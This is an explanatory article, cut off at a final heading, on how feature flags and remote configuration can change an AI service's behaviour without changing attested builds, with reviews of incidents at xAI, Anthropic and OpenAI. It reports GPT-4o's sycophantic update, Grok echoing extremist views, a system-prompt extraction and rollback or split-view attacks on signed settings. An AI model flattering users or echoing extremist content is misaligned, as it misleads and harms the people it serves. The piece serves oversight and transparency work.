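# Feature flags and remote configuration in AI services: what build attestation misses and how to cover it

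## How settings change an AI service that build attestation says is unchanged

A feature flag is a named setting that switches a software behaviour on or off, or selects a variant of it, without a new build. Remote configuration is the wider practice of storing settings centrally and sending them to programs that are already running. Companies that offer AI models over the internet rely on both. These settings can include the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message, which model answers, and the score at which a filter blocks a reply. An engineer can change them within seconds.

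Outsiders can check what software a service runs using build provenance, which links a program to its source code, and remote attestation, which links a running machine to a particular program. Both use cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any byte of a file changes. These hashes usually cover the program and the machine's boot image but not settings that arrive later, so two services with the same attested identity can behave differently. Settings changes have already altered the behavior of Grok, Claude and ChatGPT in public use.

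### Why large services keep settings outside the build

A configuration service stores settings and delivers them to running servers or clients. These often apply new values without restarting, which engineers call hot reload. Twitter said one of the main benefits of its own system was that engineers could deploy and reload a configuration change separately from the software that uses it.

If a new feature controlled by a flag crashes the site, an engineer can turn the flag off instead of rebuilding and redeploying the program. Flags also allow gradual rollouts, in which a feature reaches one per cent of users, then ten per cent, and A/B tests, in which the company gives different groups of users different values and compares the results.

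*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang, Kooburat, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2015) reported that thousands of engineers were changing the site's live configuration thousands of times a day. Some changes moved traffic between regions or adjusted monitoring alerts, and others updated machine learning models.

Configerator, Facebook's central tool for managing settings, kept them in version control, like source code. Changes went through up to four safeguards: automatic validators, code review, integration tests for anything that affected the front end, and a canary test, which tried the new value on a small group of live machines first. A canary test might begin with 20 servers, move on to a cluster of thousands, and fail the change if users of those machines clicked noticeably less than users elsewhere. This test took about ten minutes. The approved change then needed about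 5 seconds to enter the shared repository, another 5 for a program to pick it up, and 4.5 to reach hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents, for a total of under 15 seconds.

Engineers shipped new code early but disabled, and a companion tool, Gatekeeper, switched it on for chosen users, so two people using the same build of the site could see different products. Gatekeeper first tested conditions, such as whether the user worked at Facebook, lived in a certain country or had a certain phone, and then admitted a set percentage of the users who met them. A new feature typically went to its own developers first, then to 1, 10 and 100 per cent of employees, then to 5 per cent of users in one region, and finally to the whole world in similar steps. The full set of flags, together with the rules that decide which user or request gets which value, is called a ruleset, and Facebook's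 engineers could edit theirs live.

The practice has grown since. According to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, over 99 per cent of the thousands of services at Meta, Facebook's parent company, now use Configerator, and at peak times people and automated tools together make several sets of changes every second. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 15 configuration commits for every code commit for Meta's mobile apps, and more than 2,700 changes to parameter values on an average workday. The Android version of the largest app had 26,770 parameters, of which about 69 per cent, or more than 18,000, were true-or-false switches.

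Changing settings this quickly can make a service less reliable, and operators know it. *Fail at Scale* (Maurer, 2015), a Facebook engineer's account of outages, showed that the company breached its internal reliability targets less often at weekends, when traffic held steady but staff made fewer changes. Meta's *Trust but canary* (2026) still presents canary tests and gradual rollouts as the way to change settings safely, and adds that faster, AI-assisted development makes safeguards more necessary.

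The safeguards have gaps. A canary test sometimes fails a harmless change, and a change that triggers many tests is more likely to fail at least one. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has a 23 per cent chance of passing six tests, and dropping the least reliable test raises that to 76 per cent. Meta therefore skips unreliable tests, and has since seen one large incident that a skipped test might have caught. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a review of the Facebook paper of the same title, also raises the question of whether canary tests would detect slow faults such as memory leaks, or damage to another application.

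Canary tests can also miss changes in how an AI model behaves. They check for crashes, exhausted memory or falling engagement, and a change that makes a model answer questions it used to refuse may leave those measures unaffected or improve them. The whole process also serves the operator, and gives users and outside auditors no way to find out which values are in force.

### The settings that alter a model's behaviour

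An AI service has the ordinary settings of any large website, plus several that directly affect what the model does. Each of the following can change while the program and the base model stay the same.

| Setting | What it controls | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's instructions to the model, ahead of the user's words | Alter tone, opinions, or which topics the model will discuss |
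| Model routing | Which model answers a given request | Send some users to a smaller, cheaper model |
| Sampling defaults | How much chance enters the choice of each next word | Make answers more varied or more repetitive |
| Reasoning effort | How much intermediate work the model does before it answers | Trade accuracy on hard problems for speed |
| Safety-classifier threshold | The score at which a filter blocks a prompt or reply | Let through material that the filter used to stop |
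| Adapter selection | Which small set of extra weights modifies the base model | Give the same base model different habits or skills |
| Tool permissions | Which outside tools, such as search or email, the model may use | Let the model act where it could only write before |
| Logging level | How much of each request the server records | Put full conversations into the operator's logs |

Unlike the other settings, the logging level has no effect on the replies, so a user can't detect a change to it by comparing answers. Changes to most of the other settings are hard to detect because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway, so a single strange reply is weak evidence of a change.

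A setting can be more than a number or a switch. Facebook's *Location-Aware Distribution* describes the delivery system that replaced the 2015 one and raised the maximum size of a single update from 5 MB to 100 MB, which is enough for a small adapter. At that size, the difference between configuring a model and replacing part of it is mostly which system delivers the file.

### Which bytes the checks cover

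Build provenance is a signed statement of which source and build process produced a file. The build platform compiles one revision of the source code, hashes the resulting file and signs the statement. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, recommends a format that identifies the file by its hash and lists the build's parameters, its dependencies and the platform that ran it. Someone who later receives the file hashes it, then checks that the hash matches the one in the statement and that the source and builder are the expected ones.

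Provenance thus covers the bytes of the finished package and links them to the source. It lists the parameters given to the build, but not the values that the program fetches while running. The SLSA specification documents this limit. Its list of threats runs from the software's producer to its use, and the example for use is an attacker who exploits default credentials, a bad setting in a sound program. The specification does not address that threat.

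Provenance also describes a file, and a file may or may not be what a machine is running. For that one needs a measurement: a hash of software or data, recorded so that the machine can report it later. Edgeless Systems' *Hardware attestation*, the documentation of an AI service named Continuum, gives a good idea of what a chain of measurements takes in. While the machine boots, software hashes each new component before it runs, and a security chip (here a virtual one) folds the hash into a register:

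`new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the component)`

The sign ‖ means joining two strings of bytes end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a modified kernel changes the final value, and software that loads later cannot restore the original. In Continuum, the chain runs from the bootloader through the kernel and its command line to the root filesystem, which the machine mounts read-only with integrity protection. Another register records user programs as they run. Its value differs between runs, so a checker has to test the event log against a policy instead of comparing the value with a constant. None of the boot measurements include a threshold that the server downloads an hour after booting.

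Measurements are only useful to outsiders if the operator cannot fake them, and here the hardware comes in. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A confidential VM is a virtual machine that runs as a trusted execution environment. Remote attestation is a hardware-signed report of measurements that lets a distant party check what is running, and that party, whether a user's device or an auditor, is the verifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how an AI service can use such a report to protect a user's prompt. In outline:

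1. The TEE creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in its own memory, and asks the hardware for a report.
2. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the public key. Usually it also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expects.
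4. If they match, the verifier encrypts the prompt with the public key, and only the attested environment can decrypt it.

The most convincing source for the expected measurements is a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the published source code and get the same bytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program inside the TEE be a generic loader that receives the model's weights in encrypted form from outside, because anyone may inspect the program and so it can't contain secrets. They note that the same program can then serve different models. Even with a reproducible build, a matching measurement then doesn't establish which model is answering unless the designers add a separate check on the weights.

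A transparency log addresses another weakness, which is that an operator could secretly run a special version against one target. The log is a public, append-only record of published artifacts. The operator submits the hash of each release, and the log arranges the entries in a tree of hashes with a single signed hash at the top. In a log of a million entries, a chain of about 20 hashes is enough to prove that a release is in the tree. The verifier accepts a machine only if its measurements match a release in the log, so the operator must either publish the special version, where researchers can find it, or fail the check. However, the log covers only the artifacts that the operator submits. If those are all software releases, a changed setting leaves no public trace.

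### A limit that moves from 0.50 to 0.80

Consider an invented service. Its inference server, the program that runs the model, gives each draft reply a harm score between 0 and 1 and compares the score with a limit that it gets from the configuration service:

```
limit = settings.get("block_limit", user)
if harm_score >= limit:
    return refusal
return reply
```

The limit starts at 0.50. An engineer turns on a flag that raises it to 0.80, and the server hot-reloads the new value.

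| | Before the flag | After the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the server binary | A | A |
| Measurements in the attestation report | M | M |
| Reply with harm score 0.35 | sent | sent |
| Reply with harm score 0.65 | blocked | sent |
| Reply with harm score 0.90 | blocked | blocked |

The binary contains the comparison and the name of the setting, but the setting's value is stored elsewhere. Nobody has rebuilt the program, so its hash and provenance are the same and the transparency log has no new entry. The measurements were taken when the machine booted, so a verifier who asks for a new report gets a new signature over a new random number but the same measurements, and correctly concludes that the software is unchanged. Yet every reply that scores at least 0.50 and less than 0.80 now reaches the user. Reading the source code does not help much either, because the verifier can learn from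 it that a limit exists but not what its value is.

As a remedy, an operator can pack the settings into a configuration bundle, a versioned package that is signed and delivered as one unit. The bundle is identified by its hash, the configuration digest. The signature proves who approved the bundle, but not that the bundle is current or that everyone has the same one.

Suppose the operator of the invented service decides that 0.80 was a mistake and signs a new bundle that restores 0.50. Whoever controls delivery can mount a rollback attack by continuing to send the old bundle, whose signature will still verify. The attack is hard to distinguish from normal operation, because well-designed servers keep using old settings when something breaks. In Facebook's 2015 design, applications used a copy of their settings on the local disk if the delivery system failed, and Maurer argued that running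 on stale configuration is generally better than returning errors.

The operator could also create a split view by sending an auditor a bundle with the 0.50 limit and certain users one with 0.80, while each of them believes that everyone has the same bundle. This, too, commonly happens without any intent to mislead. For example, a ruleset like Gatekeeper's, which turns the flag on for a tenth of the users in one country, gives an auditor in another country the stricter filter.

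### Teaclave's rule for runtime settings

*Configurations in Teaclave* describes two kinds of configuration in Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform that runs services inside TEEs. Teaclave's build tools compile the build config into the services, so remote attestation covers it. This config includes the root certificate for checking attestation reports and the public keys of auditors. The services load the runtime config, which includes settings such as network addresses, when they launch. Teaclave assumes that an attacker may control the operating system, so developers must make sure that even a malicious runtime config cannot break the confidentiality or integrity of data, and any setting that could do so has to go in the build config.

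The rule clearly covers an AI service's logging level, because a value that copies prompts into an outside log breaks confidentiality. Whether it covers the harm limit is less clear. A malicious value of 1.1 would turn the filter off, since no score can reach it, but nobody would have read or corrupted any data. The rule covers the limit only if "integrity" includes the service behaving as its operator promised. That seems the right reading for AI services, though it goes beyond what Teaclave's documentation asks for.

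Some settings can stay outside the build and still satisfy the rule. The developers of the invented server could compile in a ceiling of 0.60 and have the program reject anything higher. Attestation would then cover the ceiling, and a verifier who had read the source would know the limit is at most 0.60, whatever the configuration service sends. This works for numbers and short lists of permitted values, but not for a system prompt, because no simple check separates harmless instructions from harmful ones.

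Moving such settings into the build is safer but makes changes much slower. Every change would need a new build, a new log entry, new expected measurements for every verifier and a server restart, and each arm of an A/B test would need its own build. This would be unworkable for a company that changes thousands of values a day. The operator who finds that 0.80 lets dangerous replies through would also be unable to return to 0.50 in 15 seconds. Some confidential machines reduce this problem with a hardware field that can hold a digest of the configuration. The attestation report then covers the settings chosen at start-up, while the program stays the same.

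## Settings changes that altered Grok, Claude and ChatGPT

xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published accounts of periods when their chatbots suddenly behaved badly or worked less well. The accounts usually give dates and a cause. The causes fall into changes of settings, changes of code and changes of weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

A company could put all its settings, including prompts and routing rules, in configuration bundles that two employees must sign. Its servers would refuse to load a bundle without both signatures, and the company would publish the contents in a transparency log before any server used them. Such a system might have prevented a given incident in these accounts, because the change would never have got its second signature. It might have exposed the incident sooner, by giving outsiders or the company's own engineers a dated record of the change.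 Or it might have made no difference, either because the fault was in code or weights or because nobody reading the record would have recognised the problem. None of the three companies describes such a system in its account.

### Grok's prompt in May and July 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about business software. xAI posted an explanation the next day, which VentureBeat reprinted. It said that someone had changed the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. The company did not say when it reversed the change or how it found out, though users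 had by then posted many screenshots. VentureBeat pointed out that xAI also did not name the person or give details of what had changed.

In February, a similar prompt change had briefly made Grok hold back answers about Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). xAI reversed the change after a public outcry and blamed an employee who had acted without authorisation.

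By xAI's account, both incidents were settings changes, and the signature rule would probably have prevented them. xAI already had a review process in May, but its servers evidently accepted a prompt that had not gone through it. If the servers had required two signatures, one person acting alone could not have changed Grok's replies. A manager who could order a colleague to sign could still have made the change, but the log would have contained the new instruction from the start, and the public would not have had to guess its wording.

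xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and take comments on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later Grok was posting antisemitic replies, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the bot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, had brought obsolete instructions back into use. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

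To find the cause, engineers ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. They blamed a line describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. With these lines in place, Grok tended to echo extremist views in a thread. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and said it was publishing the new prompt.

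This incident is harder to classify, because engineers changed code and the code changed the prompt. xAI presented the update as its own, not as a rogue employee's, so a signature would not have stopped it. Whether a log would have helped depends on what the company records. A log of the prompt file might have had no new entry, since the old lines came in through the code. If the server had hashed the operator's full instructions just before they reached the model, and refused to continue unless the hash matched a signed bundle, the obsolete lines would have halted the bot at 11 p.m. unless someone had signed them first.

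### What a prompt on GitHub can show

By July xAI had been publishing its prompts on GitHub for two months, so the lines it blamed should have been there. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. He reported this in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, a post about another version of the chatbot. He concluded that xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and urged it to update the site automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

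Even if the public copy updated automatically, a reader couldn't work out the exact text the model receives. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, which a program fills in while the service runs. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developer site's copy of the May release, includes a sentence about searching the web that appears only if a switch named `disable_search` is off. Another sentence, about remembering past conversations, appears only if `enable_memory` is on. The template on GitHub doesn't show how the switches are set, so two switches leave four possible prompts, and ten would leave 1,024.

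Published prompts can also be incomplete. Anthropic has posted the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and promised to log changes to them. The Future of Life Institute noted that the published prompts do not cover the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, and that Willison had found the descriptions of Claude's tools missing. As of July 2025, OpenAI and Google had no comparable practice for their leading models.

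Even a complete and current file would not prove much, because nothing connects it to the server. GitHub identifies each version of a file by a hash, so two readers can confirm they have the same text. But Grok's servers do not send users a hash of the prompt they have loaded, so users cannot check that it matches the file on GitHub. xAI could post one prompt and run another, by accident or on purpose, or create a split view.

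Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable alternative. Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, did not reveal its prompt when a user asked. Willison first treated this as secrecy, then learned that it might be a display fault. He later added that the prompt text other users had obtained might have come from a web search that found the published prompt for ordinary Grok 4, and decided that it was impossible to tell.

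Publishing a prompt's history still helps outsiders test a company's explanation afterwards, although it doesn't help them catch an unpublished prompt while it is running. Willison could notice the missing line only because there was a public history to check it against. xAI also kept posting changes. Willison (2025) reported that in mid-July the company adjusted the prompt again, because Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought, and shared the details on GitHub.

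### Misrouted requests and a wrong server setting at Anthropic

Anthropic's faults were less dramatic than xAI's but lasted longer. In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. On 17 September the company published McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which traced the complaints to three overlapping faults. One was in the compiler that translates programs for the chips, so it counts as a code fault. The other two were in how Anthropic routed requests and configured its servers.

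From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), an upcoming one of a million tokens, or pieces of words. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose, reaching 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

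The fault affected some users and platforms much more than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages tended to go there too. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misrouted message. The share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

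The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally made the model assign a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had syntax errors. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September.

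Anthropic's own tests missed the decline because, McAllister explains, they were not sensitive enough and Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback. The company therefore relied on complaints, and it thanked users in its running status report, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed feedback that had helped it isolate the faults. But it had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes, and when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

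A signature rule would not have prevented either fault, because nothing suggests that anyone acted without permission. A log would probably have exposed both sooner, because engineers could have compared the dated entries for the load-balancing change and the TPU setting with the complaints. Few outsiders would have guessed from a performance setting that Claude would produce Thai characters, but a customer who saw them could have checked what Anthropic had changed that week.

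A list of approved bundles would not have been enough to detect the misrouted requests. The long-context servers may have had the configuration Anthropic intended, but ordinary requests reached them by mistake. Each reply would also have needed to include the configuration digest of the server that produced it. A developer whose requests kept going to the wrong server could then have noticed that a colleague's replies had a different digest.

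The privacy rules make such records more important. If Anthropic ran Claude inside trusted execution environments, its engineers would see even less of what users see and would have to rely more on records of what they had changed and when.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic explained another decline in quality, this time in Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not in the API. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed it to three separate changes. They affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a general and inconsistent decline.

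| Change | Started | Reversed or fixed | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Setting |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, then by mistake on every turn | 26 March | 10 April | Code |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Setting |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting. A notice in the program explained the new default. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic responded by making the setting easier to see and change. Most people left it at medium anyway, and after more complaints the company restored the higher default. A signed log would have made practically no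 difference, since the change was deliberate and Anthropic had announced it.

The second change was meant to make returning to an old session cheaper. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to it later. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had chosen its edits. Human reviewers, automated reviewers and several kinds of test all missed the bug.

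A log of settings might have shortened the search for this bug, although the bug itself would not have appeared in it. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, because two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment running only inside Anthropic, made the bug hard to reproduce. A list of the experiments active on their machines would have shown them that they weren't using the same product as their customers. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

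The third change was meant to make the new Opus 4.7 model less wordy. Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the instruction in the 20 April release.

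In this case, a log could have exposed the change sooner if it had included the instruction's text. Users could have read the word limits on the first day and compared results with and without them. A hash would have been much less useful. Anthropic withdrew the instruction in a numbered release of Claude Code, so build provenance for the program may well have covered it, but users could not have learned about the word limits from the release's hash.

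Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also plans to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable. Only its own staff can see these checks being carried out. When users accused the company of not being open, it told Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. The account is detailed, but Anthropic published it only after dealing with all three problems.

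### The GPT-4o update and its stopgap prompt

OpenAI's best-known reversal was of a change to model weights. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it replaced GPT-4o, a heavily used ChatGPT model, with a newly trained version. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for replies that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

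Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test measured things like thumbs-up ratings and usage, which flattery may well raise.

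By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took around 24 hours.

Signing and logging the configuration would not have prevented the problem, because OpenAI had approved the launch and the fault was in the weights. If the log had included a hash of the weights, outsiders would have learned that there was a new version, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* already disclosed an update on 25 April. That entry described the changes to the model's responses as subtle, and OpenAI later admitted that its notes had contained too little detail.

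Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the updated GPT-4o into revealing its system prompt. He compared it with the prompt after the rollback and found differences that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI's explanation was about training. The log would have given outsiders a dated copy of each prompt, so they could have separated any lines that arrived with the update from those OpenAI added on Sunday night as a remedy.

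OpenAI's monitoring worked better in June. The company withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected a rise in content flags. This, too, was a change of model, and OpenAI caught the problem without any public record of settings.

### Which model answers, and for how long it thinks

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT an "autoswitcher" that chooses between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. The autoswitcher broke on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was out of action for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). He also promised to adjust how the system chose between models and to make it clearer which one was answering, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025). Neither statement explains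 whether the failure came from a setting or from code, so it is hard to say whether a signature would have helped. A label on each reply naming the model would have let users see that the switching had gone wrong.

OpenAI soon began to use routing for safety as well. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 September, announced that some sensitive conversations would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Its main example was conversations showing signs of acute distress. By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system, and users were complaining of unexplained switches between models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system routed each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

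This did not satisfy everyone. Users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety", according to The Decoder, and TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that even paying subscribers could not turn the switching off. On 3 October OpenAI changed the destination for sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, when the user had chosen automatic routing or a model that does not reason. OpenAI had improved GPT-5 Instant, and its release notes stated that the model now handled such conversations as well as the reasoning model did.

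OpenAI wanted this routing rule, so nobody would have refused to sign it. A log would have exposed the details sooner, including when testing began and which models were involved. Users would still have needed a label on each reply to know which of their messages the rule had rerouted. Publishing exactly what triggers the router would let people word their messages to avoid it, but OpenAI could publish the dates and model names without that risk.

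On the day it announced safety routing, OpenAI also said it was buying Statsig, a feature-flag and A/B testing company whose tools it already used. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) says that the platform had played a central role in how OpenAI shipped products. OpenAI put Statsig's founder in charge of engineering for ChatGPT. The purchase did not itself change any model's behaviour, but it confirms that OpenAI develops ChatGPT with the same kind of tools that Facebook built for its website. The announcement presents the deal as a way to experiment faster and does not mention letting users see which experiments they are in.

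ChatGPT users could choose how long the GPT-5.2 Thinking model worked on a question. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered the Standard and Light levels because it had observed that users preferred faster answers, but it also lowered the Extended level by mistake. It restored that level on 4 February, so for 25 days people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before. OpenAI's release notes mention the January change only in the February entry, and they don't include how many people were affected or how OpenAI found the error.

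This is the only one of these incidents in which a signed bundle might have prevented an honest mistake. A reviewer who expected two numbers to change would have seen three change. If the reviewer had missed the mistake, any user could have found it in the log, because numbers are much easier to compare than prompts. This assumes that each level had its own entry in the settings. If a program calculated the Extended level from the Standard one, the bundle would have shown only the two expected changes.

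OpenAI was more open about a prompt change that month. On 22 January it announced that it was updating GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational, but the announcement did not include the new instructions.

Outsiders can only sort incidents this way when a company explains what went wrong. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reported that their providers had identified no common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the three services may share a supplier that failed. With public logs, anyone could at least have checked whether one of the companies had changed its settings shortly before.

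## Signed settings and experiments in Chrome and Firefox

Chrome and Firefox already do much of what the signed and logged system for AI services would require. Both browsers get flags and experiments from a central server and check a signature before accepting them. They run on the user's own computer and their source code is public, so anyone can read exactly what they check and what they don't check.

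### Chrome's variations seed

Google calls Chrome's experiment system "variations." Google's *Understand Chrome Variations* explains that each experiment, or study, tries different versions of a feature for a fixed time, after which users with a non-default version return to the default. Chrome downloads a configuration bundle called the seed, a single file containing the studies and the rules about who takes part.

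The seed-handling code in Chromium (2014), the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, includes a public key for checking Google's signature. When a seed arrives, the browser does the following:

1. It decompresses the data. If the server sent only the differences from the previous seed, the browser uses its stored copy to rebuild the whole file.
2. It parses the result and rejects a malformed file.
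3. It checks one signature over every byte of the rebuilt seed, using ECDSA, a standard signature scheme, with the hash function SHA-256.
4. It stores the seed together with its signature, and checks the signature again whenever it loads the seed from disk.

A change to one study therefore invalidates the whole seed. Svitkine's *Enforce variations signature verification* made Chrome refuse to store a seed that fails the signature check and discard a stored seed that fails it at start-up. The start-up check detects edits made by a program on the user's computer after Chrome has accepted the seed.

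Along with the signed seed, the server sends the user's country and a date. Both help decide which studies apply, but the signature does not cover them. Since some studies run only in certain countries, a server could change a user's studies by reporting another country, without changing the seed. An AI service that signs its rules would have the same gap if it chose the facts about each user that the rules depend on.

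Chrome itself determines each user's experiment groups. On ChromeOS, a program described in Chromium's *evaluate_seed* runs early in boot and determines the group for each early-boot experiment. Google's engineers limit the program to one megabyte of disk space, so evaluating a ruleset takes little code. In Brave, another browser built on Chromium, studies take effect only after a restart, so a new seed does not change a session in progress.

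A correctly signed seed can still crash the browser, so Chrome keeps an older one, the safe seed, to fall back on. When Chrome successfully fetches a new seed, it saves the one it was running on as the safe seed. A successful fetch is a sensible test of the running seed because a browser that can still download seeds can also download a repair. Chrome stores the user's country and language with the safe seed so that it can apply the seed's rules to the same values as before.

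Chrome counts crashes and failed downloads to decide when to fall back. Only a successful download resets the crash count. A session without a crash doesn't reset it because, according to the comments in Chromium, a bad seed might crash the browser most of the time but not always. The same file sets the limit for failed downloads at 25 in a row. If the failures continue, Chromium uses no seed and relies on the browser's built-in defaults.

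Because of the fallback, an attacker without a signing key can still push Chrome back to older settings, and eventually to its defaults, by blocking enough downloads. An AI service that copied this design would need safe defaults. In the invented service with the harm limit, the built-in value should be 0.50 or lower, so that cutting off the configuration service cannot loosen the filter.

### Firefox's signed collections

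Mozilla delivers settings to Firefox through a system called Remote Settings, which groups them into collections of records. Staff edit a collection, and reviewers approve the change. Firefox checks for updates every 24 hours and when it receives a push notification, according to Mozilla's *Remote Settings*. The server can attach conditions to a record, such as a language or browser version, and Firefox evaluates them locally.

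The records are in JSON, a text format that allows several spellings of the same data. These two lines mean the same thing but have different hashes:

```
{"id": "a", "limit": 0.5}
{"limit":0.50,"id":"a"}
```

The server and the browser therefore convert the records to canonical JSON, which allows only one way to write the same data, before signing or checking them. In Mozilla's published verification code, the signed text is a fixed prefix, the records sorted by identifier, and the collection's timestamp. Because the timestamp is signed, nobody without the key can make an old collection look new.

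Both sides have to produce exactly the same bytes, which was difficult when the feature was new. Mozilla's *ADR 0001* (2021), a record of an earlier design decision, describes early signatures that were out of date or covered the wrong data. Several experiments failed completely or in subtle ways.

Chrome trusts a single key that Google has built into the program, while Firefox trusts a chain of certificates. Mozilla's *Content Signature* explains that every signature comes with the address of a chain, usually of three certificates. The browser has the hash of the root certificate, which signs an intermediate certificate, which in turn signs the certificate for the key that signed the settings. This lets Mozilla replace the signing key about once a month without releasing a new browser. Mozilla wanted this protection in addition to the usual encrypted connection because someone who broke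 into a Mozilla server or a content delivery network could otherwise send false settings from a trusted address.

The last certificate also has a name, and each part of Firefox accepts only the name it expects. This prevents one application from signing settings for another. However, the signed text does not include the collection's name, so this check does not protect collections that share a certificate name from each other. A safer bundle format would include the service name and the type of settings in the signed bytes.

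If a signature check fails, Firefox downloads the whole collection again. If that fails too, it restores the previous records if their signature is still valid, and otherwise the copy packaged with the browser. Some collections have no packaged copy, so these can end up empty. In the Firefox bug report *Prevent leaving the local DB in empty state after signature verification failure*, leplatrem warned that this could remove users from experiments. An empty blocklist would be worse, because it would block nothing.

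Some programs that read these collections do not verify their signatures. In April 2024, Mozilla's *Client Specifications* listed five clients. Only two could verify signatures, and in one of those the check was optional. Desktop Firefox verifies new data when it arrives but, unlike Chrome, does not normally recheck the stored copy when reading it, because that would slow the browser down.

Tor Browser, a privacy browser based on Firefox, doesn't fetch these settings remotely. Tor Project's *Review Mozilla 1981367* refers to a patch that makes the browser use only the settings packaged in the build. The hash of the build then covers the settings too, as in Teaclave's build config, but Tor's developers have to release a new version to change a setting.

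### Who gets a 5 per cent rollout

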